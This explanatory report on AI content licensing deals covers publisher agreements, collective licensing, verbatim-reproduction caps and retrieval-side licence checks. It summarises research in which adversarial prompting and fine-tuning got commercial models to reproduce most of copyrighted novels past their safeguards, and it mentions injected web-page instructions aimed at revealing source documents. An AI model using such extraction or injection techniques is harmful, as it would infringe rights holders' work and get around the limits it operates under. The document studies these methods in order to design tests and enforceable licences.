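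Google has avoided the word "licence". Press Gazette notes that Google presented its first AI agreements, in December 2025, as extensions of existing commercial partnerships with publishers, mainly those under its News Showcase scheme. In 2024 The Information reported that Google would pay News Corp $5 million to $6 million a year to develop AI content, and News Corp replied that it had no AI content licensing deal with Google (Columbia Journalism Review). Whether such a payment counts as an AI licence depends on a contract that neither company has published.

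By October 2026, Google's pilot covered more than 400 publications, including Axios, CNN, the Financial Times and Forbes. Google pays them for "enhanced content rights", according to Everything-PR. Reach joined that month to supply real-time content for Gemini and AI features in Google News.

### Music and film

Universal Music Group sued Udio, whose software generates songs from written requests, and settled with it in October 2025. The companies announced a subscription service for 2026, built on a model trained on authorised and licensed music. Users' creations would stay inside the service, which the companies called a walled garden. Udio also stopped its existing users from downloading the songs they had made.

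Universal's deal therefore mainly restricts where the output can go. This makes sense for music because a generated song could compete with Universal's own catalogue on Spotify for years, whereas a summary of a news story has little value the next day. Udio can enforce the limit fairly well by removing the download button, though a user can still record the sound. The announcement did not disclose the size of the settlement or how artists would share in the licence fees. A later section discusses a question about older models raised by Warner Music's deal with Udio's rival Suno.

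In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year deal that would let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short clips with more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars. The deal excluded actors' likenesses and voices. The companies said they still had to negotiate definitive agreements, so there may have been no final contract to publish at that stage.

Press reports said that OpenAI was not allowed to train its models on Disney's material. Sora can draw Mickey Mouse only if its weights already encode something of his appearance, or if OpenAI gives the model reference pictures when a user asks for a clip. In the first case, Disney would be licensing the results of earlier training while forbidding more of it. In the second, the arrangement would be much like retrieval, and the exclusion could cover all training on Disney's material.

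OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and Disney dropped its licence agreement along with its planned $1 billion investment. The licence was tied to one named product and ended with it, which is the trade-off of tight drafting.

### Yahoo's collective licence, step by step

Most of these deals are between one owner and one developer. The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), called the RSL Collective until November 2026, instead sells a single licence on behalf of many publishers. According to its launch statement, quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026), the group includes more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its first commercial licensee is Yahoo Scout, Yahoo's AI question-answering tool.

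Publishers join the collective first, on terms that John Boyden, its head of partnerships, set out at an industry webinar in April 2026. A publisher pays no membership dues, can join one month and leave the next, and remains free to sell directly to any developer (Veseling 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*). Such easy exit suits a retrieval licence much better than it would a training licence.

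Yahoo pays a blanket fee for access to everything in the collective. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Doug Leeds, the ILC's co-founder, would not disclose the amount but said it is based on "demand-side revenue", presumably the money the licensee earns from the product. The percentage rises as that revenue grows. With invented rates of 5% on revenue of $10 million and 15% on revenue of $100 million, the fee would rise from $500,000 to $15 million, or thirty times as much for ten times the revenue. That is why the scale would appeal to a small newcomer and worry a large developer.

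The collective then deducts its costs. Boyden compared it with ASCAP, the American society that collects royalties for songwriters. ASCAP keeps part of the royalties to cover salaries, offices and technology but makes no profit.

Publishers share the rest according to how much of their content the product uses for grounding, retrieval or display, and whether the answer credits them. In *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, Deck (2026) quotes this rule from Guaglione's report. An article that the product uses only to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results shown with a credit to the Associated Press.

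Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that $1 million is left to distribute for one month, and that the rules give one point for checking a fact and four for a credited display. If all the publishers together earn two million points, each point is worth 50 cents. A small site such as Like Company's, with 300 checks and 50 credited displays, would earn 500 points and receive $250. If Scout answers twice as many questions the next month but earns no more revenue, each point will be worth only 25 cents. A publisher's income would therefore depend on the use of other publishers' content as well as its own, as a musician's income on Spotify depends on other musicians' streams. Leeds accepts the Spotify comparison only in part, because songs are much more alike than pieces of web content.

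Under these rules, publishers earn money for retrieval that readers never see, which most announcements of one-to-one deals do not mention. However, publishers have to trust Yahoo's count of it. A later section covers the usage reports that could support that count.

When Scout launched in January 2026, its main model was Anthropic's Claude, and it found sources on the open web through a Microsoft Bing service (Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026)). Licensed text may therefore reach both Anthropic and Microsoft, and the launch statements do not cover what either may do with it. Because Yahoo relies mainly on a model that another company trains, it gave up little by paying only for use in answers.

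The price agreed with Yahoo, the first customer, is also weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would accept, because Veseling lists Yahoo among the publishers that the collective already represented, and a Yahoo editor worked on the RSL standard. On launch day, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Its model used the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has signed with the ILC.

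### Payment by use

Other buyers have also moved towards paying by use. Bria, an AI company that started with licensed images, signed a deal with the News/Media Alliance in March 2026 that any of the trade group's roughly 2,200 members can join. Bria splits revenue equally with each publisher, based on how often Bria's business customers use the content. The Alliance supplies a template contract (Digiday). Microsoft runs a marketplace where People Inc. is paid per use (Digiday). ProRata promises publishers half of its revenue.

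A flat fee costs the developer the same however often it uses an article, so the developer has no reason to avoid the publisher's work. If the developer pays for each use, it may prefer a free source that is nearly as good. The ILC avoids this problem by charging Yahoo a blanket fee, while still paying each publisher by use. A share of revenue is worth little to publishers until there is revenue, and Rob Kelly, who hosts a podcast on media and AI, says that as far as he knows ProRata's publishers have not yet received any money.

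### Is training fading from contracts?

Kelly, who once ran content licensing for the magazine publisher CMP Media, keeps a spreadsheet of 99 AI licensing deals. The Media Copilot published his figures in *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By his count, training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of deals, and retrieval is catching up.

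The apparent steep fall may only reflect a difference in what the two figures measure. A deal that covers both training and retrieval but emphasises retrieval includes training without emphasising it. The Times's deal with Amazon could be classified either way. Kelly's current figure is therefore consistent with almost every new contract still allowing training.

The mix of deals also affects training's share of the total. Kelly's list runs from a $100 million arrangement between the New York Times and Google to Yelp's recent agreement with OpenAI, which puts a button in ChatGPT's answers for requesting a quote from a business such as a plumber. Yelp gets customers as well as payment for text. Each deal like Yelp's lowers training's share, even if no newspaper has withdrawn training rights.

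*A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* (Guaglione, 2026) found that the agreements of 2025 typically let technology companies train language models on publishers' content, often including paywalled articles. In June 2026, MediaPost's *Google Eyes Broader Publisher Licensing* reported that Google was asking publishers for wider rights, including the right to train its models, so that it could test new AI features in Google News.

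Google's request shows that at least one of the largest buyers still wants training rights, but not whether publishers agreed or at what price. The pilot had grown to more than 400 publications by October, but a publisher could presumably license its work for Gemini's answers and refuse training rights. It is also unclear why Google would pay for those rights when an American court might let it train for free. It may want paywalled archives, protection in Europe, or fewer lawsuits.

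In October 2024 Reuters sold Meta the right to use its reporting in real-time answers (Digiday), and deals described as covering only this use have since become much more common. In July 2026 the Australian company Nine licensed its journalism to Microsoft for answers in Copilot, with snippets and links. Bria and Yahoo bought similar rights. Anthropic has reportedly signed a deal with the Associated Press for live election results in Claude, which would be its first with a news publisher.

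The market has probably gained many retrieval deals without losing its training deals. Buyers have reason to spend on retrieval because *Bartz* lowered the value of a bare permission to train, while chatbots still need current news. But the largest reported contracts tend to bundle the two uses, and a count of deals gives Nine the same weight as News Corp. Kelly does not think that training is finished. He expects the supply of new material to keep growing, and says only that money is moving towards uses that occur when a model answers a question.

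Brookings objects to treating training and retrieval as separate markets. It argues that retrieval is useless without a model that can read and write, and that developers built this ability partly from publishers' unlicensed work, so a fee for retrieval alone leaves publishers unpaid for the earlier copying. A publisher could fairly use this argument to ask for a higher price, but it is a weaker reason to merge the permissions. A publisher that wants to charge for both uses is better off with two clauses and two prices, because it can then withdraw one permission without the other.

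Brookings also warns that publishers who sign now may be giving up larger claims that courts have not yet decided. That depends on whether the contract releases the developer from liability for past training. Announcements rarely mention releases, although a release could be the most expensive clause in the contract for a publisher with a strong copyright claim.

### How few contracts are public

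No full contract appears to be public for any deal in the table. Brookings calls the one-to-one agreements confidential and says that publishers are "negotiating blind", without knowing how often developers use their content or how much money it earns.

Securities law does little to make these terms public. A company listed in the United States must generally file a contract that is material and outside the ordinary course of its business, but it may black out sensitive terms. News Corp had revenue of about $8.5 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $50 million a year from one developer would be around 0.6% of the total, which may be too little to make the contract material. Reddit, a smaller company that depends more on selling data, told investors before its 2024 flotation that it had signed data licences worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years. The disclosure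 is unusually precise, but it doesn't include the licences' wording. A later section covers Reddit's rules on deleted posts, which matter more for enforcement.

Despite this secrecy, there is good evidence that some contracts grant training and display together, because Axel Springer and the Times said so. Evidence that a contract forbids training is much thinner, since companies like to announce what they have agreed to do and seldom list what they have not. If a press release describes only attributed answers, the contract may ban training, permit it, or not mention it, and Kelly or anyone else compiling a list could not tell which.

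The public record is not enough to estimate reliably how many licences cap excerpt length, cover copies that the developer finds elsewhere, or let the publisher inspect the developer's records. Even the figures quoted as market prices are based on a handful of the largest publishers. A small publisher negotiating now will learn more about wording from the RSL specification, which anyone can read, than from any of the deals reported in the news.

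## Limits on verbatim reproduction and how they are tested

The clearest public limit on how much licensed text an AI system may reproduce comes from HarperCollins, whose terms became public because it had to ask thousands of authors individually whether their nonfiction books could go into an AI licence. *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, a notice from the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, reports that the developer must keep its system from outputting more than 200 consecutive words "and/or" 5 percent of a book's text. The fee is $5,000 per title, split equally between the author and HarperCollins. The Guild did not know which developer had signed, but Bloomberg identified it as Microsoft in November 2024.

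### What 200 words and 5 percent allow

In any book longer than 4,000 words, a single continuous passage reaches the 200-word limit before the 5 percent limit, so the percentage matters only once a system has shown several passages. In an 80,000-word book, for example, 5 percent is 4,000 words, which is about sixteen printed pages or twenty 200-word passages.

The first problem is the phrase "and/or". If both limits apply, the system must stop after twenty 200-word passages. If the developer has to meet only one, it could show 4,000 words in a row, or the whole book in 200-word passages separated by a line of commentary. A court would probably reject this looser reading because it makes the cap almost useless. The phrase comes from the Guild's summary, and the contract itself may be clearer, but three other points would still need settling.

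| Open point | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Per answer or in total | 4,000 words over the life of the licence | 4,000 words per answer, so twenty answers can cover the book |
| Per user or all users | All users share one allowance | Each user has an allowance, so twenty users can assemble the book |
| Exact or near-verbatim | Lightly altered text counts | One changed word in every 200 keeps each exact run under the limit |

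A product would be hard to run under the strict reading of the first two rows. Once twenty people had each seen a different page of a popular book, the system would have to refuse a reviewer who wanted one sentence. An allowance per user over a fixed period, such as 30 days, is probably the most workable compromise, though the developer would need user accounts and would have to record what each user has seen. On the third row, the licensor should insist on the strict reading, because a model that replaced one word in every 200 would copy 99.5 percent of the book without breaking a limit on exact runs.

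Informa, the British owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, has disclosed less about its own limit. It announced a non-exclusive agreement with Microsoft in May 2024, in a trading update that appears in DirectorsTalk's *Informa PLC delivering growth and momentum, strong operating performance* (2024). Informa would receive more than $10 million for initial access and undisclosed payments over the next three years, according to The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research*. The company also mentioned "limits on verbatim text extracts" but gave no number. AIhub's *An academic publisher has struck an AI data deal with Microsoft* (2024) suggested that the phrase refers to fair use, but a contractual cap of some kind seems more likely, because Microsoft had a licence.

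A Taylor & Francis spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the agreement reflects those the publisher already has with many other partners, so other licensees may well work under similar limits. Bloomberg Law's *Academic Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025) reports that the purpose of Microsoft's access is to train language models. If so, the limit has to govern what a model reproduces from its weights, and there is no retrieval record to show which text an answer drew on. Without a way to measure memorisation, neither side can tell whether Microsoft is complying with the limit.

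### The 50-token test

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test for verbatim reproduction. Researchers take 100 tokens from a text in the training data, give the model the first 50, called the prefix, and let it write the next 50. They count the passage as extracted only if all 50 match the original. For the dolphin article, the model would receive roughly the first two sentences and would have to write the next one or two exactly as the journalist did.

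*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (A. Feder Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words of English, as the field's minimum for a valid claim of extraction. Hungarian usually takes more tokens per word than English, so 50 tokens of the original Hungarian dolphin article would cover fewer words. A contract for material in several languages should therefore state any length limit in words or characters.

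The minimum is needed because a good model can guess short phrases that it has never seen. The probability that a model writes a given continuation is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

P(y₁ … y_ℓ | prefix) = P(y₁ | prefix) × P(y₂ | prefix, y₁) × … × P(y_ℓ | prefix, y₁ … y_ℓ₋₁)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model which has never seen a passage gives each correct token a probability of 50 percent, while a model that has memorised it gives each one 99 percent. Over ten tokens, the first model has about one chance in 1,000 of writing the passage and the second has a 90 percent chance. Over fifty tokens, the second model still has a 60 percent chance, but the first has less than one chance in a million billion. A tester who tries thousands of passages could therefore get a ten-token match by luck, but would almost never get a fifty-token match that way.

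Real prose is less even than this because some stretches are formulaic, so the length has to be checked by experiment. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested different lengths on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training period and 5,000 from later entries, which the model should not have seen. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the older passages and 1.84 percent of the newer ones, which were counted as false positives. Prediction could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With fifty tokens, the rates fell to 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

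Newer text of this kind is called a control. Without one, a tester can mistake other behaviour for memorisation. In the crudest case, the prompt contains a passage and asks the chatbot to repeat it. Capable models do this equally well with old and new text, so success does not show whether they were trained on the passage.

Good controls are easier to find for some licensors than for others. A newspaper publishes new articles every day by the same reporters in the same house style. A publisher of novels needs a later book by the same author, and there will be none if the author is dead, as Arthur Conan Doyle is. Controls can also be contaminated by text the model was trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping* as the control for *The Hunger Games*, but it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is in any large model's training data. They had to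 remove such quotations before comparing the books. A newspaper would have the same trouble with press releases, stock phrases and quotations from its own archive.

### Extraction as a probability

The standard test takes the model's most likely token at every step, so it produces one fixed answer. A chatbot usually samples at random from the likely tokens, so the same question may produce the exact passage on one try and a paraphrase on the next. Probabilistic extraction measures how often the exact passage would appear.

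Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that the Llama 1 13B model had a 14.3 percent chance per try of continuing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. The standard test did not count the passage as reproduced, because the model's most likely continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's.

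If a passage has probability p of appearing on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as extractable when the probability of producing it in one try, p, is at least 0.001. At exactly that level, the passage appears once in 1,000 tries on average, but a tester who makes 1,000 tries has only a 63 percent chance of seeing it at all. A tester who stops after 100 has a 90 percent chance of missing it. It takes about 3,000 tries to be 95 percent sure of catching it. A licensor whose few dozen prompts turned up nothing has therefore learned very little about a product that answers millions of questions.

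The calculation also has to allow for small changes to the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measure these by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. For OLMo 2 32B, 1.42 percent of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word, rising to 2.57 percent when near-verbatim versions were included. A limit on exact copying alone would have missed over 40 percent of the extractable passages.

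Measuring near-verbatim copying by brute force takes a lot of computation. Over a trillion 50-token texts differ from a given passage in at most two places, and estimating a probability as low as 0.001 by sampling takes about 100,000 samples per passage. One method avoids most of this work by following only the model's most promising continuations and adding up the probabilities of those that come close to the original. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the probability of near-verbatim copying, using about as much computation as 20 samples.

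However, the method needs the probability of each token, which someone using a commercial model through its public interface generally cannot get. For an exact match, a developer can calculate the probability of a passage in a single run of the model, while the licensor has to estimate it from thousands of answers. That is a good reason to have the developer run the test, provided that someone else can check the result. A later section covers audits.

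A model can also memorise passages that are almost impossible to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later Dan Brown novel as a control. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the control. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5 percent of the book, but only 12.3 percent was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries, or 18.7 percent if small changes were allowed. Extracting the least likely of the memorised passages would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second.

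For an output limit, the relevant figure is the 12.3 or 18.7 percent, because users will never see the rest. The larger figure could matter to a licensor who argues that the weights themselves contain a copy, though even the Munich court relied on lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could extract long passages from commercial models trained not to recite books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried eleven in-copyright books and two in the public domain on four models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if the reply was close enough to the original, kept asking it to continue without supplying any more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed adversarial prompting.

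Near-verbatim recall is the number of matched words divided by the length of the book. To avoid counting coincidences, the measure excludes matching stretches of fewer than 100 words, but it joins stretches separated by a few differing words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were the most striking.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching stretch | Cost of the run |
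|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table is a poor guide to which model is safest, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the best run. The results aren't typical of books in general either, because the researchers chose mainly titles that an older open model had already memorised. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10 percent or less. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, but every model failed at the first step with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel, and with a control novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained. Most of Informa's monographs are surely closer to *The Duchess War* than to *Harry Potter*.

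The GPT-4.1 result illustrates why the wording of the HarperCollins cap matters, although HarperCollins doesn't publish *Harry Potter* in the United States. The model reproduced about 3,200 of the book's roughly 77,000 words, which is under the 5 percent limit, but its longest matching stretch was 821 words, about four times the 200-word limit. This looks like a breach if the developer must meet both limits, but may not be if it need meet only one. Whether the 821-word stretch exceeds the 200-word limit is also arguable, because a stretch can include small differences, and the exact runs inside it may all be shorter than 200 words.

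Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of models released in 2026. The results above therefore describe products that are more than a year old, and Anthropic had already removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by the end of November 2025. The procedure still worked on some of the systems on 9 December, three months after the researchers had told the companies about it. Newer models may be better protected, or they may simply not have been tested, so a licence that covers successor models needs a new test for each one.

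Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal companion to this research, reports that Llama 3.1 70B wrote hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* near-verbatim from a prompt containing only the first sentence. A developer can't keep a promise to limit output once the weights are public. A licence that caps verbatim output should therefore either forbid the release of weights or require the model to pass the test without any safeguards before release.

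### The dispute over five-word matches

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of copyrighted books. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper in its 2026 programme. This matters for licences because several developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so a customer could undo protections that a developer had promised to a publisher.

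The researchers fine-tuned each model to expand plot summaries into full text, then tested it on books not used in the fine-tuning. They divided each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one at about half its length, and asked the fine-tuned model to write the excerpt from the summary 100 times. They marked every passage in the book where any answer matched at least five consecutive words, and removed runs of five or more words that also appeared in the summary. The coverage score is the share of the book's words that remained marked.

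Some of the results are hard to explain without memorisation. The longest passage in a single answer exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, so the fine-tuning had not just taught them one writer's style. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, scored up to 92 before its developer trained it to behave as a chatbot and between 10.5 and 24.5 afterwards. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised its score to between 49.7 and 80.3, so the chatbot training had apparently hidden the text without removing it.

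Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but objects to the coverage score. The main objection is that five words are far too few to count as a match. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 percent even though no answer contained a match of more than 20 words from its own excerpt. Cooper co-wrote the Ahmed study, which uses a stricter measure, and published the critique in September 2026 because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked about citing the paper it criticizes.

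The summaries may also have leaked the answers. Suppose an English version of the dolphin article reads "Kozsó wants to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton", and the summary reads "The singer Kozsó hopes that freshwater dolphins can come to Lake Balaton". A model that has never seen the article could easily write the original sentence from the summary, which supplies the names, the animals and the order. The summary and the sentence share at most three consecutive words, so the filter removes nothing and all nine words count as memorised.

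A control would have shown how much this matters. Cooper wanted the researchers to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, but they did not. They did run a control in which they fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. They described the extraction as minimal, but Cooper points out that GPT-4o still scored 19.4 percent. If that score is minimal in a control, a score of 20 percent elsewhere can't mean that the model memorised a fifth of a book.

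Cooper's last objection is that the extraction was expensive. The study had the models write about 100 times the length of each book, which Cooper estimates cost around $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book. The output was scattered fragments, and anyone who wanted to put them in order would need the book. A reader seems unlikely to choose this over buying a copy, which weakens the argument that such outputs replace sales, but not the evidence that the text is in the weights.

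Liu and colleagues do not seem to have published a separate reply, but a later version of their paper adds three analyses that bear on the critique, one of which breaks coverage down by match length. In the experiments across authors, 76.6 percent of the covered words came from matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6 percent came from matches of 50 words or more. Average coverage was 48.5 percent, so these long matches covered only about 3 percent of the average book. They covered far more of some books, including 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 percent of *The Hunger Games* with GPT-4o.

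The new version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance, by comparing answers written for one book with an unrelated book. The average was 11.1 percent, well below the main results, but it doesn't measure leakage because those answers came from summaries of the wrong book. The third analysis found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match the model produced. This reduces concern about the long matches, which Cooper had already accepted, much more than about the five-word matches that make up most of the score.

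The evidence so far supports Cooper on the average book and Liu and colleagues on a few famous ones. The headline figure of 85 to 90 percent is not a good measure of how much of a book a model has memorised. But publishers of bestsellers have good reason to worry about fine-tuning, much more than publishers of obscure books do. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's popularity on the review site Goodreads and its coverage score.

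### Writing a test into a licence

A licence that sets only a word limit leaves the parties to dispute all of these questions after something has gone wrong. A fuller version for a deal like the HarperCollins one might read as follows, with illustrative wording and figures.

> Product Y shall not show any one user, in any period of 30 days, more than 200 consecutive words of a Book or more than 5 percent of a Book in total. A passage counts if no more than one word in ten differs from the Book. Text that the user supplied or that the Book quotes from others does not count. Before releasing any version of Model X, Licensee shall select 300 passages at random from the Books and 100 from the ten best-selling Books. With retrieval and output filters switched off, Licensee shall give the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculate the probability it assigns to the next 50. Licensee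 shall do the same for 999 passages from comparable books published after the model's training data ends, and shall report every result to Licensor.

The output limit and the test use different measures. The 200-word limit applies to one continuous passage, so compliance depends on the longest match, and a single answer with 460 consecutive copied words would breach it regardless of its coverage score. The 5 percent cap applies to the total amount copied, so it needs a coverage measure with a minimum match length. Without one, an ordinary novel would breach the cap by chance, since unrelated text already scored 11 percent in the five-word count. Fifty tokens is the obvious minimum, and the test uses it to detect memorisation before any user has seen an answer.

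The number of passages to test depends on how rare a problem the licensor wants to catch. If none of 300 random passages is extractable, the licensor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all passages are. A random sample from a large catalogue could still miss the one bestseller that the model has memorised, so the clause adds a second group.

If the developer won't calculate probabilities, the licensor can sample the model's answers instead. Three thousand tries for each of 300 passages is 900,000 queries. At an assumed 100 tokens per query and $10 per million tokens, that would cost $900, which a publisher with a seven-figure licence can afford. The licence should expressly permit this testing, because the developer's usual terms might otherwise prohibit it or its abuse detection might block it.

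The controls are there to show whether a high probability means memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn the comparison into a simple figure for each passage:

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

If a passage ranks above all 999 controls, the chance that an unmemorised passage of the same kind would rank as high is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. This figure applies to each passage separately, so the parties have to allow for how many they test. If they accept any figure under 1 percent as proof of memorisation and test 400 passages, they should expect about four false alarms even from a model that has memorised nothing.

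A licensor who only wants to enforce the output limit doesn't need this proof. If Product Y shows a user 300 words of a book, it has broken the limit, whether the words came from the weights, an index or a web search. The controls matter when the licensor makes a claim about training, such as that a developer with a retrieval licence also trained on the books. Even then, a strong result shows only that the model was trained on the text, not which copy was used. Liu and colleagues found that 80 of their 81 test books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections, so a model could have learned a licensed book from a copy the publisher never delivered.

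The clause does not cover adversarial prompts or fine-tuning, and the parties will probably disagree about both. A developer can fairly argue that someone who spends $120 and puts in considerable effort to extract a novel from a chatbot is not an ordinary user. A publisher can answer that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced three quarters of a novel for $2.44 in response to a plain request. One workable approach is to treat text produced in response to ordinary requests as a breach, and text that needs adversarial prompting as a fault that the developer must fix within an agreed time. If the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, the test should cover at least one fine-tuned version.

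News articles need different limits. In a 400-word story, 200 words is half the article, while 5 percent is 20 words, or roughly a sentence. The "short excerpt" in the earlier model clause needs its own figure, and there is no agreed one. The EU's right for press publishers exempts "very short extracts" without saying how long they may be. Liu and colleagues mention a 2024 benchmark of copyright compliance that used 160 characters, or about 27 English words. A limit of 40 words or 10 percent of the article, whichever is less, would let a chatbot quote a sentence or two and still give readers a reason to click. Because retrieval leaves a record of the passages the model received, the developer can check this limit by comparing each answer with its sources, without a 50-token minimum or controls.

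The parties also have to agree whether a product must pass the test with its output filters on or off. Testing with the filters off measures what the model has memorised, while testing with them on measures what a user can see. The licensor should ask for both results, since a model that passes only with the filters on will breach the limit whenever they fail.

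## Filters on retrieval and on output

While a product is running, a developer can enforce licence terms before a document reaches the model and before an answer reaches the user. Checking documents works for yes-or-no terms, such as an end date or a list of countries. A limit on how much text can be reproduced requires checking the answer, because a model that was allowed to receive a whole article can still repeat too much of it.

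### Checking a licence before retrieval

Suppose Like Company has signed the model clause, and the parties have added a region and a figure for the "short excerpt". The developer can turn the terms into a small record:

```
licence:   LC-1
uses:      index, answer, excerpt   (no training)
product:   Y        model: X
users in:  Hungary
ends:      31 December 2028
excerpt:   40 words at most
```

The developer cuts the dolphin article into passages for its index and attaches the label LC-1 to each one. When a user in Budapest asks about dolphins at Lake Balaton, the system should:

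1. Collect the facts that the terms depend on: the user's country, the product, the model that will write the answer, and the date.
2. Find the licences that allow this combination.
3. Search only the passages that carry those labels.
4. Check the terms again just before giving the chosen passages to the model.
5. Record the question, the passages, and the reason for allowing or refusing each one.

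*AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI systems inside companies, includes contractual permissions, geography and time limits among the things a retrieval system should check.

Many systems search everything and then remove the forbidden passages in application code, where a bug can let one through. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such bugs over 1,000 queries and found a leakage rate of 0.2 percent, and no leaks when the database itself applied the restriction. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites these figures to conclude that late checks are far riskier than early ones. The figures are weak evidence, since a system that leaked on 0.3 percent of queries would still show no leaks in 1,000 queries about one time in twenty. But the reasoning is sound, because a later bug can't release a passage that the search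 never returned.

The checks also work best on fixed fields. The same survey describes ARBITER, a filter that uses AI to infer which passages suit a user's role. Over 389 queries, it scored 0.89 on F1, which counts both wrongful blocks and wrongful passes, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. A licence that bars use "in a competing news service" requires the software to make the same kind of inference, which is another reason to name the permitted product.

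### Where retrieval checks fail

A licence check that relies on a stored copy of the terms can miss later changes to them. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a commercial search service that filters results by permissions stored with each document at indexing. These permissions concern which employees may read a file, but a licence check could work the same way and have the same problems. For files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, a preview feature captured permissions only at the first indexing, according to *Diff Insight Report* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation. Later changes therefore had no effect until the customer indexed the file again. Microsoft also warns that the service might not enforce permissions beyond the first 1,000 entries on a SharePoint file.

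If the developer copies the end date onto every passage and Like Company then ends the contract early, the old date stays in the index. The developer can avoid this by storing only the label LC-1 on the passages and keeping the terms in a single register. One change to the register then withdraws the whole archive from the next question onwards. Holding a document's details and its embedding in separate systems can also cause a delay, but a much shorter one. *Beyond Similarity Search* measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between the two updates. A licensor can ignore that gap and ask how often the developer refreshes its licence data.

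A cached answer skips retrieval, and so skips the licence check. The developer can store the licence labels with each cached answer and check them before reusing it. Embeddings need protection too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that attackers can recover approximate text from an embedding, and that access rules on the original text do not prevent this.

The check misses copies on other websites even when the software works correctly. A user in Vienna asks the same question, and the system correctly leaves out Like Company's passages because LC-1 covers only Hungary. A live web search then finds the dolphin story on an aggregator's page that carries no label. The developer could compare each fetched page with the licensed articles and apply LC-1 to any page that largely copies one. This is better than refusing every unlabelled page, which would leave a product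 that answers from the open web with few sources. Whether the contract requires the comparison depends on how it defines "Articles".

Permission to retrieve a document also doesn't determine how much of it the user may see. Sidley points out that retrieved text may appear word for word in an answer, so every question carries a new risk of copyright infringement. It recommends technical limits on how much retrieved material goes into the output. The simplest limit is to send the model fewer passages. A model that receives 150 words of an article can't quote 400 words from the index, although it might reproduce more from its training data.

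Users sometimes try to get a system to reveal the documents behind its answers, and a web page that the system fetches can contain instructions with the same aim. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, argues that permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once it has the text. The second check in step 4 therefore keeps out text that the user has no right to see. The per-user allowance is there to stop users from collecting an article one permitted excerpt at a time, and the software that tracks the allowance should take no instructions from the user.

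### Matching an answer against protected text

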